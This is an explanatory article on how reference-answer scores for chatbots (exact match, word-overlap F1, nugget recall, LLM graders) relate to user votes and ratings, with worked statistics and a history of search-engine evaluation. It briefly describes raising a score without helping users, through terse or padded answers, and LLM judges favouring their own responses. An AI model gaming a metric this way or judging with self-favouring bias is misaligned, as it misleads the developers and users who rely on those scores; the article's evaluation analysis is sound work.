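# Reference-answer scores as proxies for user preferences in generative AI systems

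## What is a reference-answer check, and what is it meant to stand for?

A reference-answer check is an automated comparison between a system's answer to a test question and a reference answer that the test's makers have judged correct in advance. The comparison yields a score, often the share of questions the system got right. Developers of generative AI systems, such as chatbots built on large language models (LLMs, programs that produce text), run these checks on sets of dozens to thousands of questions. They often treat the score as a proxy for how well the system serves its users. A proxy is a measure that stands in for another that is slower or more expensive to obtain.

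A reference-answer check most often stands in for user preference, meaning which of two answers or systems a user chooses. The check's makers decide what counts as good before any system has answered, whereas each user in a preference test decides afterwards, by unwritten standards.

### The kinds of check

*Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering* (2023), a study of how to score systems that reply in full sentences, includes the question "Where are One Direction from?" with the reference answer "London, England". The pop group's members grew up in several different towns, so even this reference is open to dispute. One system might answer "One Direction are from London, England" and another "Manchester, England".

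The simplest check is exact match, which scores an answer 1 if its text is identical to the reference and 0 if it is not. A program first removes trivial differences. *BOS Summary* (2026) follows the standard routine, which puts everything in lower case, deletes punctuation and the words "a", "an" and "the", and collapses repeated spaces. Some tests also accept numbers that are close to the reference. In *AfriEconQA* (2026), a set of questions on World Bank economic reports, 78.2% counts as a match for 78%. The London answer still scores 0 under these rules, because its four extra words remain.

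That kind of failure is common. For the 2023 study, graduate students judged 1,200 answers from four models of the time and found 961 of them correct. Exact match accepted only 22% of those 961, and it passed just one of the 239 wrong answers. Ispas, Simon and colleagues (2025) rechecked 400 of the students' labels for *Towards Lighter and Robust Evaluation for Retrieval Augmented Generation* and corrected some, but a few bad labels cannot explain a gap that large. In *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026), a study of why models fail to recall facts, exact match also did worse than an LLM judge (a language model that rates or compares answers) because it fails correct answers that contain extra words.

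Word-overlap F1 gives partial credit. It combines precision, the share of the answer's words that also occur in the reference, with recall, the share of the reference's words that also occur in the answer:

$$P=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the answer}},\qquad R=\frac{\text{shared words}}{\text{words in the reference}},\qquad F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

The London answer has six words and shares two with the reference, so its precision is 2/6, its recall is 2/2 and its F1 is 0.5. If a question has several reference answers, only the best match counts. Both measures became common largely through *SQuAD* (2016), a set of over 100,000 reading questions on Wikipedia articles. *SQuAD* also scored people by comparing one person's answer with the answers of others. They reached 77.0% on exact match and 86.8% on F1, and lost points mostly because their answers differed in inessential words,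 as with "monsoon trough" and "movement of the monsoon trough". A reader who understood nearly everything can therefore score well below 100%.

Developers can also use word recall alone, which does not penalize extra words. In the 2023 study, the answers that people judged correct averaged 0.85 on recall and only 0.45 on F1. But recall also gives a full score of 1 to "They are not from London, England", which contradicts the reference but contains both of its words.

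Multiple choice avoids the problem of wording. The system chooses from, say, four cities labeled with letters, and a program checks the letter. Many of the best-known tests work this way, including MMLU, a broad set of exam-style questions. But the score doesn't measure how the system would have phrased, explained or padded its answer, and people rarely give a chatbot four options when they ask it a question.

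An LLM grader that is given the reference answer can allow for paraphrase. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) uses such a grader for SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. A question entered the set only if two people independently arrived at the same reference answer. The grader compares the system's answer with the reference and assigns one of three grades. An answer is "correct" if it fully contains the reference and does not contradict it, "incorrect" if it contradicts the reference in any way, even with a hedge, and "not attempted" if it neither contains nor contradicts the reference. The researchers did not formally study the grader, but they read 300 graded answers and disagreed with two of the grades.

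Combining the three grades (correct, incorrect and declined) into one score requires a judgement about users. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and 60.8% wrong. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also a 2024 model, got 28.9% right and 36.1% wrong, and declined the rest. GPT-4o ranks higher by share correct. Wei and colleagues also describe a scheme in which a correct answer earns one point, a wrong answer loses *p* points and a refusal scores zero. With *p* set to 1, GPT-4o scores −22.6 points per hundred questions and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores −7.2, so the ranking reverses. How much worse a wrong answer is than no answer depends on who is asking and why, and a developer who reports only accuracy in effect treats the two as equally bad.

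Long answers need something else, since no single phrase can serve as their reference. The usual method is nugget recall. A nugget is one atomic fact that a good answer should contain, and the score is the share of nuggets that the answer covers. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, describe a version for a public evaluation run by the US standards institute NIST. Someone, or an LLM, labels each nugget "vital" if a good answer must contain it and "okay" if it is merely worth having. A grader then marks each nugget as supported, partly supported or not supported by the answer. The main score counts only full support for vital nuggets:

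$$V_{\text{strict}}=\frac{\text{vital nuggets that the answer fully supports}}{\text{all vital nuggets}}$$

The score depends heavily on who writes the list. For a test question about how African rulers contributed to the triangular trade in slaves and goods, Pradeep and colleagues print five sample nuggets from each of two lists, with the marks that one answer received. An LLM wrote and marked the first five, and the answer covers two of the four vital nuggets, so it scores 0.5. A human assessor edited and marked the other five, of which only one is vital, and the answer covers it, so it scores 1.

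Nugget recall also does not measure what else an answer contains. *A corrective agentic hybrid RAG and an operations-grounded evaluation* (Sainju, Jarosz and colleagues, 2026) tested a question-answering system for staff at a large X-ray facility, running the same system with ten different LLMs. Recall of vital nuggets stayed between 58% and 70%, while the share of unsupported claims ranged from 5.6% to 30.6% and was unrelated to recall. An engineer using the system would surely notice that difference, but the recall score does not reflect it. Some newer tests are designed to address this. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (Sun, Rahmfeld and colleagues, 2026), a test on simulated company documents, pairs each question with a reference answer and a list of atomic facts, and some questions add negative facts that catch an answer drawn from the wrong document.

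Suppose the makers of this last kind of check list two vital nuggets for the One Direction question: the group comes from London, and it also has roots in Mullingar, Ireland. The two sample answers then score as follows.

| Check | "One Direction are from London, England" | "Manchester, England" |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0 | 0 |
| Word-overlap F1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Word recall | 1 | 0.5 |
| LLM grader with the reference | correct | incorrect |
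| Nugget recall, two vital nuggets | 0.5 | 0 |

Exact match and F1 cannot distinguish the right answer from the wrong one. Extra detail can also lower the score on one check and raise it on another. The actual response in the 2023 study went on to mention Mullingar, and F1 for the whole response fell to 0.36. The same addition would raise the score under the nugget list above from 0.5 to 1. A score of 70% therefore means little unless the reader knows which check produced it.

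*Ragas* (Es, James and colleagues, 2023) introduces automatic measures for cases where nobody has written a reference answer. In one, an LLM judge breaks the system's answer into statements and counts how many follow from the documents the system looked up. The paper calls such measures "proxies for correctness", which puts them one step further from user preferences than a reference-answer check.

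### How a user's choice becomes a rating

The best-known record of user preference is Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena. As Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) explain in *Chatbot Arena*, a visitor types any request, sees answers from two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, for a tie, or for "both are bad". The designers chose pairs because they saw no way to get thousands of strangers to mark answers by the same standard, whereas anyone can pick the better of two. The site reveals the models' names after the vote, and only votes cast before the names appear count towards the rankings, according to Arena's *FAQ*. By 2026 Arena reported more than 82 million votes.

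To turn votes into a ranking, Arena uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model from 1952. Each system *i* has a strength, written ξᵢ, and the chance that a voter prefers system A to system B depends only on the gap between their strengths:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+e^{\,\xi_B-\xi_A}}$$

A computer searches for the set of strengths under which the votes actually cast would have been most likely. Only the gaps carry meaning, since adding the same amount to every strength changes no prediction. For display, leaderboards usually convert strengths to the scale that chess players know from Elo ratings, on which the formula becomes

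$$P(A \text{ beats } B)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_B-R_A)/400}}$$

The sample table for *Arena-Rank*, LMArena's published ranking code, rates Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 1124 and the lighter Gemini 2.5 Flash at 1061. On the 400-point scale, that 63-point gap means that voters who choose between the two would pick Pro about 59% of the time (1/(1 + 10^(−63/400)) ≈ 0.59). The gap between first and tenth place on a leaderboard can be that small.

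A rating of this sort combines many users' votes, and any one user's preferences may differ from it. In *Personalized Benchmarking*, Gârbacea, Wang and Tan (2026) fitted a separate ranking for each of 115 Arena voters who had voted at least 25 times. Under the Bradley–Terry method, the typical voter's ranking showed almost no agreement with the overall one. Much of that difference is probably noise, since the average voter had submitted 59 different requests, spread over about twenty models, and the same votes showed moderate agreement under the Elo method. Still, it would be rash to assume that any particular user would choose the top system on the leaderboard.

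Companies with a product in use can also ask users for a rating, such as a thumbs up or a number of stars. Ratings record user satisfaction, meaning how well users say the system met the need behind their request. Companies can also watch behaviour, such as whether the user copies the answer, leaves, or rephrases the query. Behaviour is free to collect and covers users who never rate anything, but it is hard to interpret. Someone who follows up with "Where did the members grow up?" may be trying to fix a bad answer or building on a good one. A user who leaves satisfied with the wrong answer, "Manchester, England", looks the same in the log as one who got the right city.

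### Preference, satisfaction and benefit

These signals can change independently of one another, as Arena's votes show. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied about 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that did not change during that time. For the same pair, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.7 percentage points a month. In fourteen pairs that voters saw often in both years, it rose from 15.5% to 23.3%. But among voters who picked a winner, the stronger model's share showed no trend in 2024.

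Chen and colleagues explain this by proposing that voters prefer whichever answer seems better but accept it only if it meets a threshold, which rises as they experience better models. Older research similarly treats satisfaction as performance measured against expectations. "Both are bad" is a rough measure of dissatisfaction, because it covers two answers at once and comes from people trying out models on a test site. Still, the finding matters for reference-answer checks because a frozen model that gives the same answers to the same test keeps the same score, even as its users become harder to please.

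Benefit to the user is different from preference and satisfaction. It depends on whether the person ended up better informed, finished the job or avoided a mistake. If someone at a pub quiz sees both One Direction answers, chooses "Manchester, England" because it is short, gives it five stars and loses the point, they preferred the answer and were satisfied with it, but it harmed them. On this question, a reference-answer check would have reflected the user's interest better than their own vote did. Measuring benefit in general requires following users after the conversation ends, because votes and star ratings don't record what happens later.

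### Why teams use the check anyway

Chiang and colleagues, who built Arena as an alternative, acknowledge that tests with fixed questions and answers are "inexpensive and reproducible". Human judgement takes much more time. In the NIST evaluation, assessors needed about two and a half hours to write the nuggets for a single question by hand, and about one hour when they edited a list drafted by an LLM. At the slower rate, writing nuggets for all 301 questions would have taken about 750 hours, before anyone marked an answer. The assessors fully judged 56 questions and 45 of the 146 sets of answers that research groups submitted, while the automatic version covered all 301 questions.

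Speed matters as much as money. A developer may try dozens of variants of a system in a week, and most will never reach a user. A set of short questions can rank the variants overnight, whereas a public vote needs an audience and time to collect votes (Arena's early data averaged about 8,000 per model).

String comparison is also repeatable. The program gives the same answers the same score every time, so a change in the score must come from a change in the answers. Votes can change even when the answers don't, if the voters' standards drift. LLM graders fall somewhere in between, and Ispas and colleagues object that graders built on commercial models are costly and make experiments hard to reproduce.

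### Three claims in one word

A team that calls its reference score a proxy for what users want may be making any of three claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Saying that a reference-answer score stands for user preferences may mean that it ranks whole systems in the same order as users would. This is system-level agreement, and it is all a buyer needs when choosing one of five models.

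A reference-answer score may also be meant to predict which of two answers to the same request a user will choose. This is answer-level agreement, and a team relies on it when it uses the score to pick which draft to show or to find out which replies went wrong. An inversion occurs when the user chooses the lower-scoring answer. System-level agreement can be excellent even when inversions are common, because errors on single answers tend to cancel out over thousands of answers. For example, a score that only ranked the two Gemini models correctly would still miss the winner in 41% of the decisive votes between them. Users also disagree with one another, which limits how well any score could predict their choices. Pradeep and colleagues found that automatic and human nugget scores, two versions of the same check, ranked whole systems much alike but agreed far less on individual questions.

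The most ambitious claim is that raising the score makes a system serve its users better. A team makes this causal claim, usually without saying so, whenever it sets the score as a goal. Comparing finished systems cannot establish it, because a more capable model may both score higher and please users more, and a developer can raise the score without improving the model. If the London system were told to reply only "London, England", its score would rise from 0 to 1 on exact match and from 0.5 to 1 on F1, but its user would learn nothing new. If the team measured word recall instead, a system could get full marks by listing every large city in England.

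## How is such a score tested against human feedback?

Inferring user preference from a reference-answer score depends on two links. The grading link is between the grader, the rule or model that checks whether an answer matches the reference, and people who judge correctness. If a careful reader would accept "One Direction are from London, England", the grader should too. The preference link is between correctness and what users choose. A grader could mark every answer as an expert would and still predict users' choices badly, because users may care more about length, tone or something else the expert ignored.

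Much of the published validation tests only whether the grader agrees with human annotators, which is far easier than testing whether its scores match user preferences. Two annotators and a few hundred answers are enough, and the annotators can use the grader's own answer key. To test the match with preferences, researchers need people who want to know the answer, at least two systems for them to compare, and a reference answer to each question they ask. Chatbot Arena users write their own requests, which come without reference answers, so even its large record of votes does not directly test whether scores match preferences.

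### Measures of agreement

Suppose four systems score 50, 60, 70 and 80 on a reference-answer check and win 40%, 52%, 48% and 60% of their comparisons in user votes. The best and worst systems are the same on both measures, but the middle two are in opposite orders. Researchers have several ways to quantify how closely two such rankings agree.

Pearson's correlation, *r*, measures how close the systems come to a straight line on a graph of win rate (*y*) against score (*x*):

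$$r=\frac{\operatorname{cov}(x,y)}{s_x\,s_y}$$

The covariance, cov(*x*, *y*), is the average product of the two measures' distances from their own means, and *s* is a standard deviation. The result lies between −1 and 1, and here it is 0.87. Spearman's correlation, ρ, applies the same formula to ranks, so it ignores how far apart the systems are. Without ties it reduces to

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

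where *d* is the difference between a system's two ranks and *n* is the number of systems. Two systems have swapped neighbouring places, which gives ρ = 0.80. Kendall's τ counts pairs of systems. A pair is concordant if both measures put the same system ahead, and discordant if they don't:

$$\tau=\frac{\text{concordant pairs}-\text{discordant pairs}}{n(n-1)/2}$$

Four systems form six pairs. Five are concordant and one is not, so τ is (5 − 1)/6, or 0.67. Pairwise ranking accuracy is the share of concordant pairs, here 83%, and equals (τ + 1)/2 when there are no ties. Papers can therefore report the same result as 0.67, 0.80, 0.83 or 0.87, depending on the statistic, and a τ from one paper is not comparable with an *r* from another.

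For single answers, researchers usually report the share on which two raters agree, or Cohen's κ, which corrects that share for luck:

$$\kappa=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

*P*ₒ is the observed agreement, and *P*ₑ is the agreement two raters would reach by chance, given how often each uses each label. The correction is often large. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges. On MT-Bench, a set of chat questions with human verdicts, κ was 33 to 41 percentage points lower than raw agreement.

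Correlation has a different weakness, since it ignores a constant error. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz et al., 2025) describes a hypothetical grader that marks answers 0.3 points too low on a scale from 0 to 1. Its marks could have a correlation of 0.95 with human marks but a κ of only 0.45. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports a similarly harsh grader in a real test on legal questions. People accepted 72% of GPT-4o's answers and the LLM grader accepted 62%, partly because it rejected answers that were accurate but underspecified. If such harshness affects all systems equally, it doesn't change their ranking, but the published percentage is still ten points too low.

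### Evidence on the grading link

In an early test in 2000, Breck, Burger and colleagues introduced a program called Qaviar in *How to Evaluate Your Question Answering System Every Day*. Qaviar drops function words, reduces the remaining words to their stems, and computes recall, the fraction of the answer key's words that appear in the answer. An answer passes if its recall exceeds a threshold. For the question "Who coined the term El Niño?", the key is "Peruvian fishermen", so an answer that mentions only a fisherman has a recall of 1/2.

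The researchers ran Qaviar on 37,927 answers that NIST assessors had already marked, from 41 systems entered in a NIST evaluation. Its marks matched the assessors' on 93% to 95% of the answers, depending on the threshold, and the Kendall's τ between its ranking of the systems and the official ranking was 0.920. The official ranking combined the marks of three assessors for each question, and rankings based on a single assessor had an average τ of 0.956 with it. Qaviar therefore ordered about 33 of the 820 pairs of systems differently from the official ranking, compared with an average of about 18 for a single assessor.

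Most of the answers were wrong, which makes the agreement figure less impressive. A program that rejected every answer would have agreed with the assessors about 85% of the time according to the paper's table, or 78% according to its text. Corrected for chance, Qaviar's agreement is still high, with a κ of roughly 0.77 to 0.81. A more serious problem is that the annotator who wrote the answer key consulted answers that the assessors had accepted, so the key and the assessors' marks were not independent. Breck and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that they meant Qaviar for daily use during development, not for choosing a winner.

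LLMs are now also used to grade answers against reference answers. Han and colleagues gave 54 models 1,994 answers to grade, along with the questions and reference answers, and had three human annotators mark the same answers 0, 0.5 or 1. The annotators agreed with one another at an average κ of 0.801. Thirty-six of the models had a correlation of at least 0.80 with the annotators' average mark, and the best model agreed with the annotators at a κ of 0.813, slightly higher than they agreed with one another.

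Smaller checks mostly give similar results. In *When Do Supervised UQ Ensembles Improve LLM Hallucination Detection?* (2026), an LLM grader and two annotators agreed on 400 short answers with a κ of at least 0.93. *ListQA* (2026) reports 92.8% agreement (κ = 0.793) on 3,313 items from list answers. The grader did less well in *BLUEX v2* (2026), a set of open-ended questions from Brazilian university entrance exams, with agreement scores of 0.69 and 0.64 against two reviewers, compared with 0.82 between the reviewers themselves.

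So graders agree closely with human annotators where answers are short and the reference is clear. But these figures probably overstate the agreement, because annotators who mark against a reference repeat its mistakes. If the reference is incomplete, the annotator and the grader may reject the same good answer, which raises their agreement. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026) found that graders that see only a reference give low marks to correct answers it omits. Training also makes annotators' judgments more alike. Han and colleagues' annotators studied model examples and then had to reach 80% accuracy in a pilot of 350 tasks, whereas chatbot users have had no such preparation.

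A team also cannot rely on a κ that another team measured. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a policy assistant for students whose answers were marked by an LLM judge using the documents that the assistant had retrieved. On correctness, the judge's κ with human raters was only 0.144, and its average mark was 1.44 out of 2, compared with the raters' 1.24. Rehman, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ragR*, checked their automated scores against two annotators on their own documents. The scores matched the annotators well overall but less well on unsupported statements. None of these studies asked users which answer they preferred.

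### Evidence on the preference link

In *RAGCHECKER*, Ru, Qiu and colleagues (2024) split an answer and its reference into separate claims and compute precision, recall and F1 over claims instead of words. To test this score, they drew 280 pairs of answers from eight systems, covering all 28 pairings of systems in each of ten subject areas. Two annotators compared the answers in each pair separately for correctness, for completeness and overall, using a five-point scale from "significantly better" to "significantly worse".

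The researchers then correlated the difference between the two answers' scores with the annotators' preference. For overall preference, RAGChecker had a Pearson correlation of 0.62, compared with 0.48 for the best measure from earlier evaluation frameworks and 0.43 for ROUGE-L, a traditional word-overlap measure. The two annotators' preferences correlated with each other at 0.70. For correctness alone, the correlation was 0.50 for RAGChecker and 0.64 between the annotators.

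This is better evidence about preference than a test of right-or-wrong marking. But the annotators had not asked the questions and did not need the answers, and they were told to focus on correctness and completeness, which the score also measures. A user who wants a quick reply to a practical question may have different priorities.

An LLM judge's agreement with human ratings can depend heavily on who the human raters are. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) had one LLM judge rate 1,600 news summaries that three experts and five crowdworkers had rated under the same instructions. Across four aspects of quality, the judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.43 to 0.61 with the experts' average, but only 0.03 to 0.07 with the crowdworkers' average. A larger judge didn't help, and the experts' average predicted the crowdworkers' ratings no better than the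 judge did.

Carelessness probably doesn't explain the gap, because each crowdworker's ratings had a correlation of more than 0.6 with those of the other four. Their ratings varied with the article but hardly at all with the system that had summarized it. The experts, unlike the crowdworkers, saw one another's scores before a second round, and Narayanan does not identify the cause of the gap. Neither group consisted of users. Still, a developer who had tested the judge only against the experts' ratings would have reported good "agreement with humans".

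It is tempting to assume that two good links make a good chain. Correlations do not work that way. If a score has a correlation of *a* with correctness, and correctness has a correlation of *b* with preference, then the correlation between score and preference can lie anywhere in the range

$$ab\pm\sqrt{(1-a^2)(1-b^2)}$$

With *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4, that range runs from −0.04 to 0.76. The result equals the product, 0.36, only if the grader's errors are unrelated to what users like. They are often related. For example, a grader that rejects wordy answers makes errors that please users who dislike wordiness and annoy those who want detail. Learning how well a score predicts preferences therefore requires comparing the two directly.

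### Whole systems and single answers

Testing a reference-answer score against user votes can give very different results for whole systems and for single answers. Suppose that system A answers 80% of requests correctly and system B 70%, and that their errors are independent. When only one answer is right, users choose it 70% of the time. Otherwise they choose at random, and the score can't help predict their choice. System A then wins 52% of the votes, so over many votes users rank the systems in the same order as the score does, but the score predicts only about 58% of individual votes.

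| Which answers are right | Share of requests | Votes for A | Votes the check predicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A's | 24% | 16.8% | 16.8% |
| Only B's | 14% | 4.2% | 9.8% |
| Both or neither | 62% | 31.0% | 31.0% |
| Total | 100% | 52.0% | 57.6% |

A wins 52% of the votes. With 2,500 votes, this small lead is two standard errors, so A would come first about 98% of the time. The check also puts A first, so it would rank the systems correctly, but it predicts only about 58% of individual votes, barely better than chance.

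Pradeep and colleagues' nugget scores follow the same pattern. When human assessors edited the nugget lists and marked the answers themselves, their ranking of 45 sets of answers had a τ of 0.887 with the fully automatic ranking, meaning about 94% of pairs were in the same order. When the sets were ranked on one question at a time, the average τ fell to 0.49, or about 75% of pairs. Much of the disagreement came from the choice of nuggets. When an LLM marked the answers using the assessors' edited lists, the average τ for single questions rose to 0.66. The researchers conclude that the automatic version can compare systems but is inadequate for debugging individual answers. *DoGMaTiQ* (2026), another automatic nugget method, shows a similar scatter on single questions despite strong agreement on whole systems.

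However, averaging over many answers does not always make a weak predictor of individual votes good at ranking systems. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, Han and Kim (2026) had five LLM judges compare the answers in 4,000 Arena votes among nine systems. The judges saw no reference answers, so this did not test a reference-answer check, but it measured agreement with real users on both individual votes and system rankings, using the same data. The median κ on individual votes was 0.22. Before collecting the data, Han and Kim had predicted that the rankings would still agree closely, with a median τ above 0.8, but the median was 0.67. Two judges put 34 of the 36 pairs of systems in the voters' order, while another put only 21 in that order, compared with the 18 expected from guessing.

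Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found, in *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, that the LLM judges that best predicted individual human choices did not always produce the best rankings of systems. A team therefore has to test a score on the task it will use it for, whether that is judging single answers or ranking systems.

### The noise ceiling

Whether 58% is a poor result depends on the noise ceiling, the highest agreement that any score could reach given how often people disagree with one another. If a share *p* of users would choose one answer to a given request, the best possible prediction is the more popular answer, which is right with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is larger. The ceiling is the average of this probability over all requests. For systems A and B it is 0.38 × 0.7 + 0.62 × 0.5, or 57.6%, which is exactly what the check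 achieves.

That ceiling holds only if users choose at random when both answers are right. If they choose the shorter answer instead, a score that took length into account would predict far more votes, and the true ceiling would be much higher. Researchers can tell these cases apart only by asking several people about the same pair of answers. Han and Kim had only one vote for each pair. Three judges from different companies all contradicted the voter in 15.8% of the cases in which each of them picked a winner, compared with the 3.5% expected if their errors were independent. The judges may share a bias, or the voters may have made odd choices, but one vote per pair is not enough to tell which.

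For ratings, Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, shows how to estimate the ceiling when several people have rated each item. The variance of the items' average ratings has two parts: real differences between the items, and noise left over because only a few people rated each one. A perfect predictor would match the first part and miss the second, so its correlation with the average ratings would be

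$$\rho_{\text{ceiling}}=\sqrt{\frac{\text{total variance}-\text{noise variance}}{\text{total variance}}}$$

Disagreement among raters of the same item gives the noise variance. Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with three ratings each. On one set of 2,500 speech recordings, an automatic quality score correlated with listeners' ratings at 0.87, where rating noise set a ceiling of 0.95. On recordings with bursts of distortion, the correlation was only 0.39, but the ceiling was also lower, at 0.70, so noisy ratings explain part of the drop.

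Cumlin's result helps explain why an automated score can agree with people better than they agree with one another, as the best models in Han and colleagues' study did. Two people's ratings are both noisy, whereas a perfect score would not be. Many papers, including those on RAGChecker and BLUEX v2, therefore set the upper limit for an automated score too low by equating it with the agreement between two people. The upper limit is roughly the square root of the correlation between two similar sets of ratings. If RAGChecker's two annotators were equally noisy and their errors were independent, their correlation of 0.70 implies a limit of about 0.84 for predicting either one. RAGChecker's 0.62 therefore leaves more room for improvement than the comparison with 0.70 suggests.

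A single ceiling for a whole test can hide differences between items, and an overall correlation can conceal a grader's failures, so *Beyond correlation* (2024) separates the items on which people agree from those on which they split. A high ceiling also does not show that the raters measured the right thing. In Narayanan's data, the experts' averages and the crowdworkers' averages were each reliable but almost unrelated to each other.

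### Too few systems, or too similar

A correlation across systems has as many data points as there are systems, however many questions or votes stand behind each of them. The usual way to find its margin of error is the Fisher transformation, which converts *r* to a scale on which errors are roughly normal:

$$z=\frac{1}{2}\ln\frac{1+r}{1-r},\qquad \text{standard error}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{n-3}}$$

For a correlation of 0.9 over four systems, *z* is 1.47 with a standard error of 1. The 95% interval for *z* runs from −0.49 to 3.43, which converts back to a correlation between −0.45 and 0.998. The data would be compatible with both near-perfect agreement and a score that tends to rank systems backwards. With 41 systems, as in the Qaviar study, the same correlation would have an interval from 0.82 to 0.95. A study that compared reference scores with human preferences for four Llama 2 models had too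 few models for a precise estimate, and more votes on those four would not have solved the problem. Rank correlations have the same problem, because a random ordering of four systems has a 1 in 24 chance of matching the users' order perfectly.

The choice of systems matters as well as their number. A test that includes both a tiny old model and the best current one will show a high correlation, since almost any sensible score can separate those two. Among systems of similar quality the same score may do much worse, an effect known as restriction of range. If the relationship is linear with even scatter, and the scores of the systems on a shortlist are only *k* times as spread out as those of the full set, the correlation falls from *r* to

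$$r'=\frac{rk}{\sqrt{1-r^2+r^2k^2}}$$

A correlation of 0.95 drops to 0.84 when the spread halves and to 0.52 when it shrinks to a fifth.

Gao and colleagues observed this decline in automatic rankings built on LLM judges. The best-known of these rankings reach a Spearman correlation of around 0.95 with Chatbot Arena. When the researchers computed τ using only pairs of systems with similar Arena ratings, excluding pairs too close for the votes to separate, agreement fell sharply. Developers mostly compare slightly different versions of one model, so the lower figure usually applies to their decisions.

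### Errors that favour one system

None of these measures shows which system the errors favor. Suppose users prefer system B to system A in 520 of 1,000 comparisons. One automated score disagrees with them in 100 cases, always in A's favor. It agrees with users 90% of the time but gives A 580 wins and wrongly ranks A first. Another score disagrees with users in 400 cases, 200 in each direction. It agrees with them only 60% of the time but gives B 520 wins and correctly ranks B first.

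von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2024), in *Favi-Score*, propose a measure of this favouritism. A system's margin is its wins minus its losses, and the Favi-Score is the average change in that margin per error:

$$\Phi=\frac{\text{margin under the automated score}-\text{margin under human ratings}}{\text{number of errors}}$$

Φ runs from −2 to 2, because turning a loss into a win moves the margin by two and turning a tie into a win moves it by one. In the example, the first score makes 100 errors and moves A's margin from −40 to 160, so its Φ is 2. The second score's Φ is 0. The researchers prove that a score with a Φ of 0 for a pair of systems always ranks that pair correctly, however many errors it makes.

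One study found some favouritism towards particular systems in every automated measure it examined, for chatbots, summaries and translations. COMET-22, for example, rates a translation partly by comparing it with a reference translation. Expert raters put a second human translation joint first out of nine, but COMET-22 ranked it far lower and placed one machine system much too high. Simple reference-answer checks can have the same fault. Exact match favours any system that answers in two or three words, whether or not users like such answers.

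LLM judges can be biased towards their own responses or those of other models. Arena (2026) reports that they prefer their own responses 70% more often than humans do. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025), a study of search systems, found that LLM judges favoured LLM-based systems so strongly that they reversed the human assessors' ranking. In Han and Kim's study, the judge with the worst ranking was an OpenAI model that showed no preference for OpenAI's systems but strongly favoured Anthropic's.

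A team can check whether the grader favours some systems by asking people to judge a sample of answers from every system and comparing the grader's errors across systems. Statistical methods can then use the human judgments to correct the score. Most of the validation studies report a single agreement figure for all systems together, which would not reveal favouritism.

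## Do reference scores rank systems in the order users do?

Published correlations between reference scores and user preferences range from below zero to 0.96. Much of this variation comes from the researchers' choice of systems and questions. Search-engine researchers encountered the same problem earlier and could study it more closely, because they could deliberately make an engine's results better or worse and observe what people did.

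### Search engines

Search researchers use a test collection in place of reference answers. It consists of documents, search topics, and assessors' judgments of which documents are relevant to each topic. An engine returns a ranked list for each topic, and a program scores the list. One common score, average precision, is high when the relevant documents are near the top and few are missing:

$$AP=\frac{1}{R}\sum_{k}P(k)$$

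Here *R* is the number of relevant documents in the collection, *P*(*k*) is the share of the first *k* results that are relevant, and the sum covers only the positions *k* that hold a relevant document. If a topic has two relevant documents and the engine lists them first and fourth, the average precision is (1/1 + 2/4)/2, or 0.75. Mean average precision (MAP) is the mean of this score over topics.

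Hersh, Turpin and colleagues (2000), in *Do Batch and User Evaluations Give the Same Results?*, tested whether a better score helped real searchers. They picked a ranking formula whose average precision on old topics was 81% higher than a baseline's. Twelve librarians and twelve graduate students then searched six new topics, three with each version, for up to 20 minutes per topic. Across all six topics, they found 39% of the known answers with the higher-scoring formula and 33% with the baseline. The difference was not statistically significant, and all of it came from one topic, which asked searchers to find as many countries that import Cuban sugar as they could.

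The better formula's lead in average precision had also shrunk, to only 17.6% over the baseline on the six new topics. The searchers' gain was 18.2%. The experiment was too small to tell whether that gain was real, so it doesn't rule one out.

Turpin and Hersh (2001), in *Why Batch and User Evaluations Do Not Give the Same Results*, extended the comparison to question answering. According to Al-Maskari, Sanderson and colleagues in *The Good and the Bad System*, 24 people looked up answers to six factual questions using engines with a MAP of 0.27 and 0.35. They did not answer significantly more questions with the better engine. But Smith and Kantor, in *User Adaptation*, point out that people with the weaker engine sent three times as many queries to reach similar success.

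Turpin and Scholer (2006), in *User Performance Versus Precision Measures For Simple Search Tasks*, used much larger gaps in quality. They gave thirty people result lists for fifty topics, with MAP controlled between 0.55 and 0.95. In one task, people had to find a single relevant document as fast as possible, and MAP had no significant relationship with how long they took. In the other, they had five minutes to find as many relevant documents as they could, and MAP was only weakly related to how many they found. A much simpler measure, whether the top result was relevant, weakly predicted speed in the first task.

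In *Do User Preferences and Evaluation Measures Line Up?*, Sanderson, Paramita and colleagues (2010) asked people which search results they preferred. They took results on 30 topics from 19 systems entered in a NIST evaluation and showed pairs of top-ten lists side by side to workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's site for small paid tasks. The workers also saw the query and a description of what the searcher wanted. One comparison in five was a trap that paired a suitable list with results for an unrelated topic. The researchers excluded the 46 workers who failed a trap, leaving 296.

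The workers' majority agreed with nDCG, a score that gives more credit to relevant documents near the top, on 65% of 247 pairs of lists. It disagreed on 27%, and the rest were ties. Agreement was 72% when one of the lists had no relevant documents, but only 58% when both had at least one. For the pairs where both did, counting the relevant documents in each list was hardly better than guessing, with 49% agreement and 42% disagreement. Sanderson and colleagues still concluded that test collections predict preferences. They had made the task difficult by choosing pairs of lists with equal numbers of relevant documents for the topic as a whole.

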